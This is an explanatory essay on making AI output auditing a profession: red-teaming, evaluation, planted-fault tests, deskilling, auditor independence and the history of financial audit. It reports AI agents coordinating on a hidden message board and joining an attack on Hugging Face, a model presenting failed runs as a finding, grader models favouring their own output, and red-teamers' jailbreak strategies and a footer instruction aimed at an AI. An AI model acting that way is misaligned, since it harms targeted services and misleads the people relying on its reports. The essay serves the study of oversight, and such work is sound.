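# Professionalizing the auditing of AI outputs: credentials, standards and communities of practice

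## Who checks what AI systems produce, and what would make that work a profession?

AI output auditing is the work of checking what an AI system says or does against stated criteria and reporting the result to someone who relies on it. From 2028 Illinois will oblige the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Yet no board admits people to this work or disciplines those who do it badly, as James and Chase Malackowski, co-founders of an AI assurance company, point out in The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?*

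Auditing AI outputs is one form of AI assurance, the wider work of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted. A UK government market study of November 2024 estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employing 12,572 people and generating £1.01 billion. Only 84 of those firms specialised in it. These figures cover goods as well as services, and every form of assurance, so the number of people who check AI outputs full time is surely smaller. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) forecasts that the market will pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall, though the government is also promoting the sector.

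AI outputs include actions as well as text. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, began communicating through a hidden message board, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, cited the episode in a speech that compared AI assurance with medicine and law, where practitioners need qualifications and answer to a code.

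### Four jobs and one chatbot

Suppose a company sells doctors' surgeries a chatbot that summarises hospital letters. In one letter, the hospital tells the family doctor to stop a patient's old blood thinner, start a new one and repeat a kidney test in two weeks. The chatbot's summary mentions the new drug and the kidney test but leaves out the instruction to stop the old drug. Every sentence in the summary is true, but the omission could lead the patient to take both drugs, which may cause bleeding.

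Four kinds of worker might catch this, though the titles are loose and one person often holds several of them.

A red-teamer tries to make the chatbot fail, to find faults before others do. They spend much of the day inventing difficult letters, such as one about two patients with the same surname, one in which the consultant corrects a dose halfway down the second page, or one with an instruction hidden in the footer for any AI to skip the list of medicines. When a letter makes the chatbot fail, the red-teamer changes it a little at a time to learn which detail caused the failure, then writes up the failure so that a colleague can reproduce it. The developers receive the write-up and repair what they can. The write-up proves that a fault exists but seldom shows how common it is. A red-teamer who concentrates on unusual letters may also never notice that the chatbot leaves out an instruction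 to stop a medicine when the letter is ordinary.

An evaluator designs and runs tests to measure what a system can do or tends to do, and how often. Here the test might consist of 500 anonymized letters, each with a doctor's list of 20 facts that a summary must keep. The evaluator decides what counts as keeping a fact, runs the chatbot, compares the automatic scoring with the doctors' own marking and calculates how much chance could have affected the result. The evaluator then reports the figures to whoever must decide whether to release or buy the product.

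If the chatbot keeps 98% of the 10,000 facts, it loses 200, and the average is the same whether those 200 are trivia or instructions to stop a drug. Even if a test of 300 letters finds no dangerous omissions, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100, by the statistical rule of thumb that the 95% upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of trials. The result is also weak evidence about kinds of letter that nobody thought to include.

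AI quality assurance is an organisation's routine checking that its chatbot's outputs are good enough to use. A surgery might receive 200 letters a week and ask a member of staff to compare 50 of the chatbot's summaries with the original letters, correct the bad ones before a doctor reads them and give the practice manager a weekly tally. This worker sees the letters that actually arrive, including those in a new template that the local hospital introduced on Monday. But if the chatbot makes one dangerous omission per 100 letters, the surgery gets an average of two a week, and the sample includes only one a fortnight. To catch that one, the worker has to read the letter as closely as the summary. Reading the summary first and skimming the letter for confirmation is quicker, but it makes a missing line easy to overlook.

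The auditor tests a claim. If the company tells a hospital that its chatbot omits a change of medicine in fewer than 1 in 1,000 letters, the auditor asks for the evaluator's data, re-marks part of it, reads the red-teamer's write-ups and checks whether the developers acted on them. The auditor may also draw a fresh sample, but by the same rule of thumb, it would take 3,000 letters without a single omission to support the claim. The auditor then signs an opinion for people who cannot check for themselves, such as the hospital's board, an insurer or a regulator. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), for example, requires the lead auditor to sign the report, which must also give the method, the personnel and the nature of the information they reviewed.

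When an auditor misses a problem, it is usually one the criteria leave out. If the claim being audited concerns medicines and the chatbot starts losing kidney tests, a competent audit may still pass it. The company may also change the model the week after the auditor signs.

All four, as described here, follow the summary only as far as the doctor's screen. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, give the example of an audit that traces patient-record summaries from a commercial language model into a second AI system, which predicts clinical risk and informs treatment. An omission in a summary may lead to a wrong risk score before any doctor can spot it. Few checks follow outputs that far. Davis and colleagues cite a count by Rismani and colleagues (2025) in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted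 the full system.

### Who the checker answers to, and what gets checked

The credibility of a test depends partly on who runs it. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study based on 15 interviews with assurance professionals and experts, sorts checking by how independent it is. In first-party checking, a company assesses its own product, as when a chatbot's developer employs the red-teamer. In second-party checking, the assessor has a contract with the company, as when the developer hires an outside laboratory. In third-party checking, the assessor has no such contract, and a public authority might make the appointment.

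By that definition, an auditor hired by an Illinois developer is a second party, although the law calls it a "third party". The British roadmap also uses "third-party" loosely, for independent firms that sell their services. Groves and colleagues accept that the distinction is blurry in practice and that people sometimes call both kinds of auditor independent. The distinction still matters because an auditor under contract to a developer risks losing a client.

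Insiders have one real advantage in their access to the system. An outsider who receives only the finished chatbot can read its summaries for a month without learning that the software cuts every letter off after two pages. Davis and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of the audits in their review used an internal approach, which they attributed partly to outsiders' difficulty getting data and model parameters.

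Audits also differ in what they examine. Groves and colleagues call an examination of a system's inputs and outputs, for accuracy or bias, a technical audit, while a compliance audit checks whether a team or organisation has completed certain processes or met certain rules. At the surgery, an auditor of procedures would check whether the policy requires 50 checks a week and whether somebody signed the sheet each Friday, while an auditor of outputs would read the letters. The two auditors can reach opposite verdicts, because a surgery with five years of signed sheets may have missed a stop instruction every fortnight, and one with no policy may employ a nurse who reads everything.

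The Illinois law mainly requires a procedural audit of whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls work. The Malackowskis observe that the large accounting firms know how to audit an organisation against a framework of controls, while the specialised AI evaluation laboratories know how to test models but do not attest to compliance. The British roadmap describes a similar split between individuals, with governance auditors needing more leadership and strategy skills and technical assessors needing deeper knowledge of complex AI systems.

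### What a profession consists of

Anyone may do these four jobs today, whereas in an established profession institutions decide who is fit to do the work and what happens when they do it badly. *Professional Software Engineering* (McConnell and Tripp, 1999) lists the usual parts of a profession, drawing on an earlier study of medicine, law, engineering and accounting. Practitioners share a body of knowledge. They learn it in formal training and then practise before taking full responsibility (in 1999, about three years of residency for an American physician and one year for an accountant). They pass an entry exam and keep studying afterwards. A professional body sets a code of conduct and can expel those who break it. In some occupations, the law also reserves the work for people whom the profession or the state has approved.

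Certification is voluntary, formal recognition that a person has met a set standard of competence. Licensing is a legal rule that only approved people may do a kind of work. Some American states speak of "certifying" teachers, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency for employment data, counts the result as a licence because a state issues it and the law requires it. Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify others, and UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, ranks it above certification. McConnell and Tripp also use the word for the approval of university courses. A nurse who passes an exam in auditing clinical AI would hold a certificate, and the laboratory that employs her might be accredited. She would need a licence only if the law barred everyone without one from approving chatbots for hospital use.

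Sociologists have long doubted that such documents make a profession. *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (Wilensky, 1964) examined the history of eighteen occupations and argued that licensing and certification are less essential than autonomous expertise and an ideal of service. On that view, AI auditing is not a profession if certified auditors aren't free to say that the checklist misses the point. Logan made a similar argument in her speech, saying that professionalism begins when "you're expected to exercise judgment rather than simply follow instructions".

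AI output auditing has few of these parts so far. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (June 2026), techUK, the British technology industry's trade association, wrote that AI assurance in the UK lacked an agreed framework of competencies, clear career paths and a professional body. A consortium that BCS leads for the government has a year to write a skills framework and a voluntary code of ethics, probably with a register of signatories.

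Published research on AI audits is just as vague about who should carry them out. In an August 2026 scoping review, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept the 58 that looked beyond the model at how an AI system connects with other components, other systems and the people around it. Only 26 of the 58 (44.8%) used the word "auditor", usually without stating the auditor's position, qualifications or skills. At most two (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification. The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches to auditing and aimed to assess 33 qualities. Nearly two thirds divided the work among several roles. In one radiology audit, for example, a radiologist and a data scientist together reviewed every case the AI had got wrong. That seems sensible, but across the review it was often unclear who led such audits and who was responsible for the results.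 In aerospace, by comparison, outside auditors must complete training in a named quality standard.

These figures reflect academic work more than commercial practice. Davis and colleagues searched mainly academic databases, in November 2024, and left out audits that examine a model alone. Nearly two thirds of the documents propose an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and researchers proposing a method have little reason to specify the auditor's credentials. Companies that sell audits in 2026 may be much more specific. Even so, about 20 of the 58 documents concern healthcare, where checking qualifications is routine, and at least 18 of those 20 cited no established standard.

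### Two hopes and a fear

People who want a profession hope, first, that its institutions would preserve evaluation skill. This is the ability to find faults in AI outputs, including new kinds of fault, and to judge how much they matter. BCS argues that professional bodies keep practitioners up to date, and McConnell and Tripp noted that requirements for continuing study are strongest where technical knowledge changes fast, as in medicine. AI changes faster than medicine, so the case for continuing study should be stronger for AI auditors, if the teaching can keep up.

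The other hope is that credentials will build trust. A hospital manager who cannot judge a test can at least find out whether the tester has passed an exam and answers to anyone. The British roadmap calls this a shortcut for customers. Practitioners seem to want this too. According to O'Sullivan, four out of five BCS members in a recent survey said they would like recognised ethical training or certification in AI. The figure deserves some caution because BCS itself offers certificates.

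The fear is that standards will make audits rigid, with auditors following a fixed procedure that no longer finds the faults that matter. Some practitioners interviewed by Groves and colleagues said that standards often constrain an audit and its results, while others welcomed the consistency. The British government favours professionalization but warns that certifying an audit process makes it static and harder to update, and may imply a consensus that does not exist.

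This could happen with the medical letters. A standard written when chatbots invented doses might tell the auditor to compare every dose in the summary with the dose in the letter. If a newer chatbot copied the doses correctly but left out the instruction to stop the old drug, the auditor would find every dose correct and sign, and the patient would go on taking both blood thinners.

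## What is skill at evaluating AI outputs, and how is it gained and lost?

A good nurse may notice that the summary omits the instruction to stop the old blood thinner, even if her checklist covers only doses. This takes evaluation skill, which consists of two abilities. One is judging an existing output, which means deciding whether the summary is good enough to use and how much any fault matters. The other is searching for failures that nobody has listed, which begins with deciding which letters to try.

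Judging a summary mostly takes knowledge of medicine. The nurse sees at once why the missing line matters, while a good programmer might take it for sensible trimming. Searching also takes a feel for how the chatbot behaves, because someone has to suspect that a dose corrected halfway down the second page will trip it up. A person can be good at one and poor at the other. Judging is much easier to test, since an examiner can set a question with a known answer. (Software testers have long argued over a similar split, between following a script and exploring.)

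### How red-teamers describe the search

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They started with the people most active in online discussions of the subject and asked each to suggest others. The group included employees of Microsoft and Google, security testers, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. After the first interview, the researchers prioritized live demonstrations because concrete examples made the conversations more productive. They then labelled passages in nearly 27 hours of recordings and used the labels to build a description of the activity, a method called grounded theory.

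Inie and colleagues concluded that red-teaming a language model has five characteristics. Red-teamers look for the model's limits, mean no harm, work by hand and build on one another's discoveries. They also have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, combining things without knowing why some combinations work. One participant compared the work to "hacking at something with a machete" and described a trance-like state of trial and error that could last an hour or two.

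The participants relied heavily on intuition. One said that much of the work was being able to "make snap judgments about what techniques will work". But some of the work was methodical. A participant who looked for bias drew up a grid, with 10 or 20 angles of attack on one side and attributes such as race, age and disability on the other, and tried the combinations. The researchers used the interviews to catalogue 12 strategies and 35 techniques, such as writing a request in computer code or putting it in a poem. Most participants kept no orderly record of their prompts or the results, though many thought they should.

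Developers kept fixing the weaknesses, some from one week to the next during the study, and by publication many of the techniques in the catalogue no longer worked on the most popular models. Strategies lasted longer. The general idea of hiding a request inside a story can be tried in a new form on the next model, even if a particular wording stops working within a month. This is some reason to think that experience of searching for weaknesses carries over, although the interviews can't show how much.

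Inie and colleagues chose people who were visible online and asked how they worked, but did not measure how often they succeeded, so the interviews do not show who was good at breaking models. Models were also easy to break at the time, and one participant struggled to recall a single case in which his team had failed. When everyone succeeds, success does not show who is more skilled. The researchers cite a later experiment by Yu and colleagues with 92 people, in which users without special training could also get models to break their rules. Participants who rated their own knowledge of such tricks higher tended to do better.

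Most of the 28 were trying to make a model do something its developers had forbidden. If the model prints a recipe for methamphetamine, the red-teamer knows at once that the attack has worked. Failures are harder to spot for the red-teamer with the hospital letters, because a summary with a missing line looks much like a good one. They may invent a letter that causes the failure they were hoping for and not notice it. In work like this, red-teamers can't search well for failures unless they can also judge the outputs.

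### When to trust a hunch

If so much of the skill is intuition, employers and examiners need to know when to trust it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) addresses this question. Daniel Kahneman was a psychologist known for showing how experts' intuitions go wrong, and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were often right. They mostly agreed, although they had expected to disagree.

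They treat intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. In one of their examples, nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified a set of signs, some absent from the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses. So with enough patient questioning, at least part of a skill that people cannot put into words can be written down and taught.

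Such intuition develops only under two conditions. The work must offer regular cues, signs reliably connected with what is happening or about to happen. A burning building gives such signs before it collapses, whereas public information gives almost none about where a share price will go. People must also have the chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is accurate. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he still felt he understood each one after the statistics had shown his predictions to be nearly worthless.

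AI evaluation partly meets these conditions. A red-teamer trying to get a forbidden recipe gets feedback within seconds and can make a hundred attempts in a day. A reviewer of medical summaries gets much worse feedback. If the reviewer flags a sound summary, a doctor will probably point out the mistake that afternoon, but if the reviewer passes a faulty one, the patient may bleed weeks later in another hospital, and perhaps nobody will connect the bleed with the summary. A reviewer who hears about false alarms but never about misses will learn to flag fewer outputs.

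Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would get typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. Because he didn't wash his hands, he infected the patients and his hunches came true. A reviewer who reads closely only the summaries that look odd has a milder version of the same problem. The reviewer will find faults only in odd-looking summaries, which will seem to confirm that faults look odd.

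Cues also go out of date as models change every few months. According to *Our latest work*, a list of publications by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, American adults can identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. Trained reviewers might do better than the general public, but any signs people had learned to look for in the older images seem to be of little use now. Cues in text may be going out of date too. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about using AI, had early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or hallucinations (confident inventions).

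An evaluator's knowledge of the subject should last far longer than knowledge of a model's habits, because a field like medicine changes more slowly than chatbots do. A nurse who knows that a patient switching blood thinners must normally stop the old one can apply that rule to a summary from any model, and the rule will still hold after many models have been replaced. Her sense that one chatbot tends to garble doses may be useless after its next update, or harmful if it draws her attention away from omissions. Judging relies more on knowledge of the subject, while searching relies more on knowledge of the model, which suggests that searching needs more frequent practice.

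Kahneman and Klein add that most professionals have "fractionated expertise", meaning they are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, and that it is hard to tell which tasks those are. They give the example of financial auditors, who may be good with hard data, such as the sums customers owe, but much worse at detecting signs of fraud. Similarly, someone auditing AI outputs might be excellent at checking drug doses but poor at noticing omissions, and feel equally confident about both.

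### Measuring skill with planted faults

Since confidence is not a reliable sign of skill, skill has to be measured, and a simple way to do this is to plant faults. For example, an examiner takes 200 summaries that doctors have already checked line by line, puts a fault in 20 of them and gives them all to a reviewer. If the reviewer flags 15 of the 20 faulty summaries and 9 of the 180 sound ones, they have caught 75% of the faults, with a false alarm rate of 5%. Both figures are necessary because a reviewer who flagged all 200 summaries would catch every fault but also flag every sound summary.

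An exam with only 20 faults would distinguish a good reviewer from a very poor one, but not from a fairly good one. Because of chance, someone who catches 15 of the 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

The score also needs translating before anyone applies it to real work. In the test, 15 of the 24 flags are right, or 62.5%. But a tenth of the summaries in the test are faulty, and in practice the share may be more like 1%. Out of 10,000 real summaries, 100 would then be faulty and 9,900 sound:

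| | Faulty summaries | Sound summaries | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of 200 | 15 of 20 flagged | 9 of 180 flagged | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| 10,000 real summaries | 75 of 100 flagged | 495 of 9,900 flagged | 75 of 570 (about 13%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but in the second there are far more sound summaries to flag by mistake. A doctor who finds that seven flags in eight are baseless may well stop reading them, and the reviewer's catch rate then hardly matters. Training would help most by reducing false alarms. If the reviewer learned to catch every fault, the share of correct flags would rise only from 13% to 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to 43%, though the reviewer would still miss a quarter of the faults.

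Even the 75% may be lower in ordinary work, where reviewers haven't been told that there are faults to find. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed worried that if hallucinations become rare enough, people forget what they look like and "stop looking for them". An organisation can guard against this by planting faults in ordinary work unannounced, as airports do when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Somebody must remove the damaged summaries before a doctor uses them. Reviewers then learn the same day which planted faults they missed, which gives them the quick, unequivocal feedback that the work itself doesn't provide.

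Planted faults are a much weaker test of searching, because examiners can plant only the kinds of fault they have thought of. One alternative is to have two red-teamers work separately on the same chatbot and compare their lists. If one finds 12 kinds of fault, the other finds 10 and four appear on both lists, then the second has found a third of what the first found. If the second has also found about a third of all the kinds of fault in the chatbot, there are around 30, and 12 of them are on neither list. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, since both people will tend to find the easy faults, but it gives some idea of how much a search has missed.

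### What hand grading adds

Much of what AI systems now produce has no source to compare it with, unlike a summary of a letter, and judging it takes someone who could have done the work. Epoch AI has been testing AI models on its own staff's jobs. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Evaluators graded the results against the standards Epoch expects of its employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) write in *We tried to automate Epoch* that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it.

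In one of the failures, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the output length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what the models could do. Every number in such a report could be accurate, so to catch the fault a grader has to wonder why so many runs came back empty and check the set-up. Researchers learn to make this sort of check by having made the mistake themselves.

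Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. The two models in the title are roughly tied at the top of Epoch's own capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. But when their work was graded by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble identifying the findings that mattered.

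The 17-point gap is not a general ranking, because Epoch chose the tasks and set the standard. Another employer with different work might have found a smaller gap or the opposite one. Even so, anyone who had bought a model for this work based on the index would have had no warning of the difference.

Having models do the grading would save much of this labour, but the models in Hong's study preferred their own output to better work by people. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased towards their own work and were sometimes more so. A developer can reduce the problem by using one company's model to grade another's output, but somebody still has to check the grades against a competent person's judgement, so developers will still need people who can evaluate outputs well.

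### Losing the skill

Some of the most discussed evidence that AI can erode such competence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced, at the end of 2021, an AI tool for spotting polyps. Doctors then used the tool for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

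Doctors working unaided found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Lost skill is one explanation, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool, and other things changed. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, against 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been hurried or tired. The later period also had different patients, who may have had fewer adenomas. Doctors who had the AI tool in that period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months before. Unless the tool was useless, something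 besides dependence on it probably lowered the detection rate. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect would last. The study gives good reason to worry that AI reviewers would lose skill, but it is a weak basis for estimating how much.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who were still learning. They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar code library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to evaluation. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did much better than people who simply had it write the code. The experiment tested learning about one library in a single short session, so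 it doesn't show what happens to someone who reviews AI-written code for a year.

People may also stop using a skill they still have. Kahneman and Klein point to research on automation bias, in which operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. A reviewer who sees a green tick beside a summary of a letter may read the summary less carefully than they would without the tick. Hiding the tick would fix this at once, but it would not help someone who had never learned to read the letter.

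### Who will read the easy letters?

Suppose the surgery installs an automated grader that compares each summary with its letter, clears nine out of ten and sends the rest to a person. The beginner who used to check 50 ordinary summaries a week now sees only the doubtful ones, which could harm their training. Kahneman and Klein explain that experts spot anomalies through typicality and familiarity, noticing that a case is strange because it departs from a pattern they know well. People learn such a pattern by reading thousands of routine letters, and a beginner who has read only the strange ones may not know how they differ from the norm. Experienced colleagues also disagree about the doubtful cases, so the beginner no longer gets clear answers to learn from.

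Routine work is already shrinking in places. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Hong and colleagues write that Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. Inie and colleagues argue more generally that reducing red-teaming to an automated process loses parts of the craft.

There is also a good case for the opposite view, that grading routine outputs wastes an expert's time. Kahneman and Klein accept that algorithms do better than people in highly predictable tasks, where a person's attention occasionally lapses, and comparing 200 doses with 200 other doses is that kind of task. A good grader would also make the reviewer's flags more reliable. If 10% of the summaries it passed on were faulty, instead of 1%, the reviewer in the planted-fault test would be right in about 62% of flags instead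 of 13%. That estimate optimistically assumes that the reviewer does as well on hard cases as on easy ones. It also leaves out any faults that the grader clears by mistake, which nobody would see.

Routine work is not a very good way to learn to spot faults. A beginner who meets one dangerous omission a fortnight, like the surgery's checker, may well miss it and never find out. A planted-fault exercise with 20 faulty summaries gives the beginner as many faults as 40 weeks of ordinary checking, with the answers at the end. But the exercise cannot include faults that nobody has thought of planting, or replace the long experience of ordinary letters that makes a new kind of fault stand out.

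Automated grading itself seems less of a danger than letting beginners lose their practice without replacing it. A surgery could keep some of that practice with little extra work by having the trainee mark 20 ordinary summaries each week before seeing the grader's verdicts. When they disagree, a doctor would read the letter and decide, which would sometimes teach the trainee something and sometimes reveal a fault in the grader.

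## How did financial auditing become a profession, and what did each step change?

Financial auditors check a sample of a company's accounts and sign an opinion. They have the same trouble as a reviewer who never hears about misses, because they may learn of a serious error only when the company collapses. Accountants and governments took about 150 years to build a profession around this work. Accountants who wanted recognition took the first two steps, and the later ones followed scandals.

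| Date | What prompted the step | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1854–55 | A threat to Scottish accountants' bankruptcy work | A title, and societies that controlled entry |
| 1896 | Lobbying by accountants in New York | A state exam, and legal protection for the title |
| 1933–34 | The 1929 crash and the Kreuger & Toll fraud | Compulsory audits, which only accountants could do |
| 1939 | The McKesson & Robbins fraud | Required procedures |
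| 2002 | Enron and WorldCom | Inspection of the auditors |

### A title, an exam and a guaranteed market

Edinburgh's accountants obtained a royal charter for their society in 1854, and Glasgow's followed in 1855. Much of their income came from bankruptcies, and a campaign to reform Scottish bankruptcy law had threatened to give that work to other people. Accountants therefore formed the profession's first chartered bodies partly to protect their trade. The societies decided who could become a member and use the title "chartered accountant", but non-members could still check books for a living.

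New York passed the first American law on certified public accountants in April 1896. The state now ran the exam, and only holders of its certificate could use the title. Accountants who had already practised for some years could apply without sitting the exam, so an early certificate did not always mean that its holder had passed it. Anyone could still do accounting work without the title, so the law was closer to certification than to licensing. Other states copied it and later added requirements, such as 150 hours of university credit.

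Before 1933, no national rule required American companies to have an independent audit. The value of American shares fell from roughly $126 billion before the 1929 crash to about $50 billion after it, according to *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB's Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives* (Logothetis, 2026). Demetrios Logothetis chairs the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which now oversees the auditors of listed companies. In 1932, auditors discovered a huge fraud at Kreuger & Toll, a month after the suicide of its head, Ivar Kreuger. According to *The greatest frauds of the last century*, the discovery helped build support for the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, which required companies to publish audited accounts before selling securities to the public. Congress debated employing government auditors but gave the job to the accounting profession. Accountants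 thus gained a legally guaranteed market and kept control of how audits were done.

### The drugs that nobody went to see

The fraud at McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, exposed a gap in the methods auditors had chosen. The company's accounts for 1937 reported assets of more than $87 million. About $19 million of this did not exist, according to a 1940 report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that the 1934 act had created (summarized in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases*, 1968). Roughly $10 million of the missing assets was inventory and $9 million was money owed by customers. The auditors, Price, Waterhouse & Co., had worked for the president's businesses for 14 years.

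That president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had convictions for commercial fraud. He and three brothers, who also used false names, ran an imaginary trade in crude drugs. On paper, McKesson bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them in their own warehouses. An agent, W. W. Smith & Company, sold them to customers abroad, and a Montreal bank, Manning & Company, collected the money and paid the suppliers. All seven firms were inventions or fronts. One brother looked after their offices and mailing addresses, and the group forged invoices, shipping notices and bank statements for the trades. In 1937 the imaginary sales came to more than $18 million.

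Price Waterhouse checked a great deal. According to a confidential letter to members from the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, the auditors testified that they had compared the stock sheets with the company's running records, checked the arithmetic, and compared prices with invoices and trade journals. The five suppliers had written directly to the auditors' offices to confirm how much stock they held. To check the debts, the auditors had tested charges to customers' accounts against invoices and shipping notices, and later payments against the bank's statements. The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours.

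But the auditors had not inspected any of the crude drugs or written to customers to ask what they owed. When the auditors suggested writing, Coster asked them not to. They decided letters were unnecessary, partly because W. W. Smith had guaranteed the company against losses on these debts. The guarantee covered only $900,000, about a tenth of the debts that later proved imaginary.

Either check would probably have exposed the fraud. Until about 1935, McKesson's records placed the drugs in its own plant at Bridgeport, Connecticut, where an auditor could have asked to see them. The foreign customers were real companies that had never done this kind of business with McKesson, so one honest reply would have raised suspicion, provided the auditor's letter went to a genuine address. An accountant from New York warned in the American Institute of Accountants' *Members' Comments on the McKesson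 & Robbins Case* (1939) that an address with an impressive-sounding name cost as little as $2 a month.

Custom explains much of the omission. The SEC found that many accountants already did both checks and considered them better practice, but that the profession treated them as optional. Accountants gave cash far more attention. A member from Georgia asked the institute why they spent so much time verifying perhaps $3 million in cash, a quarter as much on $30 million in debts, and sometimes practically none on $40 million in stock. Cash is easy to verify because a bank can confirm the balance in one letter, though at McKesson the bank was also fake.

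The auditors' hours were also badly distributed. According to the SEC, they spent about 97% of their time on the parts of the company without fraud, mostly wholesale houses, which held about 70% of the reported assets. That left roughly 630 of the 21,000 hours for the two units with fraud, which held the other 30%.

The crude drug accounts showed no bad debts, and the auditors thought them in excellent condition. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reports that when the news broke, a Price Waterhouse man exclaimed that this was "the best-run department in the business". A reviewer who expects faults to look odd would also have approved the accounts.

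### What a rule could add to judgement

The SEC blamed both the auditors and the customs they had followed. The audits had "substantially conformed" to what the profession then considered mandatory, but the SEC thought that alert and inquisitive auditors would have caught the fraud, because suspicious circumstances had recurred for years. It also rejected checking every transaction as a remedy, since the same staff would only have read more forged documents.

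By then the profession had already changed its rules. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) reprints the text that members approved in September 1939. From then on, accepted practice was for auditors to attend the stock-taking and write to debtors, "wherever practicable and reasonable", if the sums were significant. Under a provision that would have covered McKesson's five Canadian suppliers, written confirmation was enough for small amounts of stock held in an outside warehouse, but the auditor had to make further inquiries about large amounts.

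The institute maintained that existing methods had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions" and warned that the additions would cost businesses money. It also reminded the public that auditors are not experts in materials, so an auditor who attends a stock-taking can see that the barrels are there but may not know whether they contain the right drug.

The rule required auditors to inspect stock and contact debtors, but let them choose how many debtors to write to, when, and by what method. This division seems sensible, because auditors don't need to decide afresh each year whether to inspect stock, while how much of it to check depends on the client. The rule also strengthened auditors' position when a company president asked them not to contact customers, because after 1939 agreeing meant departing from accepted practice, where before it had meant skipping an optional step.

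The SEC considered writing detailed audit procedures itself, but decided to leave that task to the profession unless experience showed that it should not. It wanted methods to be able to vary between kinds of company and continue to develop.

### Enron and the inspectors

Accountants largely policed themselves for another six decades. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from Enron's audit in 2000 and about $27 million from other services to the company. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as investigators approached. Its accountants had passed the exams and knew the required procedures, but they had strong reasons to keep the client happy, and no independent public body regularly read their files.

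Logothetis describes this as a structural gap, and notes that the value of American shares fell from about $18 trillion in 2000 to roughly $11 trillion as confidence eroded, though the end of the dot-com boom must account for a good part of that. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB as a non-profit corporation under the SEC's supervision. Firms must register with the PCAOB to audit listed companies. It sets standards for their audits and can punish them. It inspects the work of firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and that of smaller firms at least every three years.

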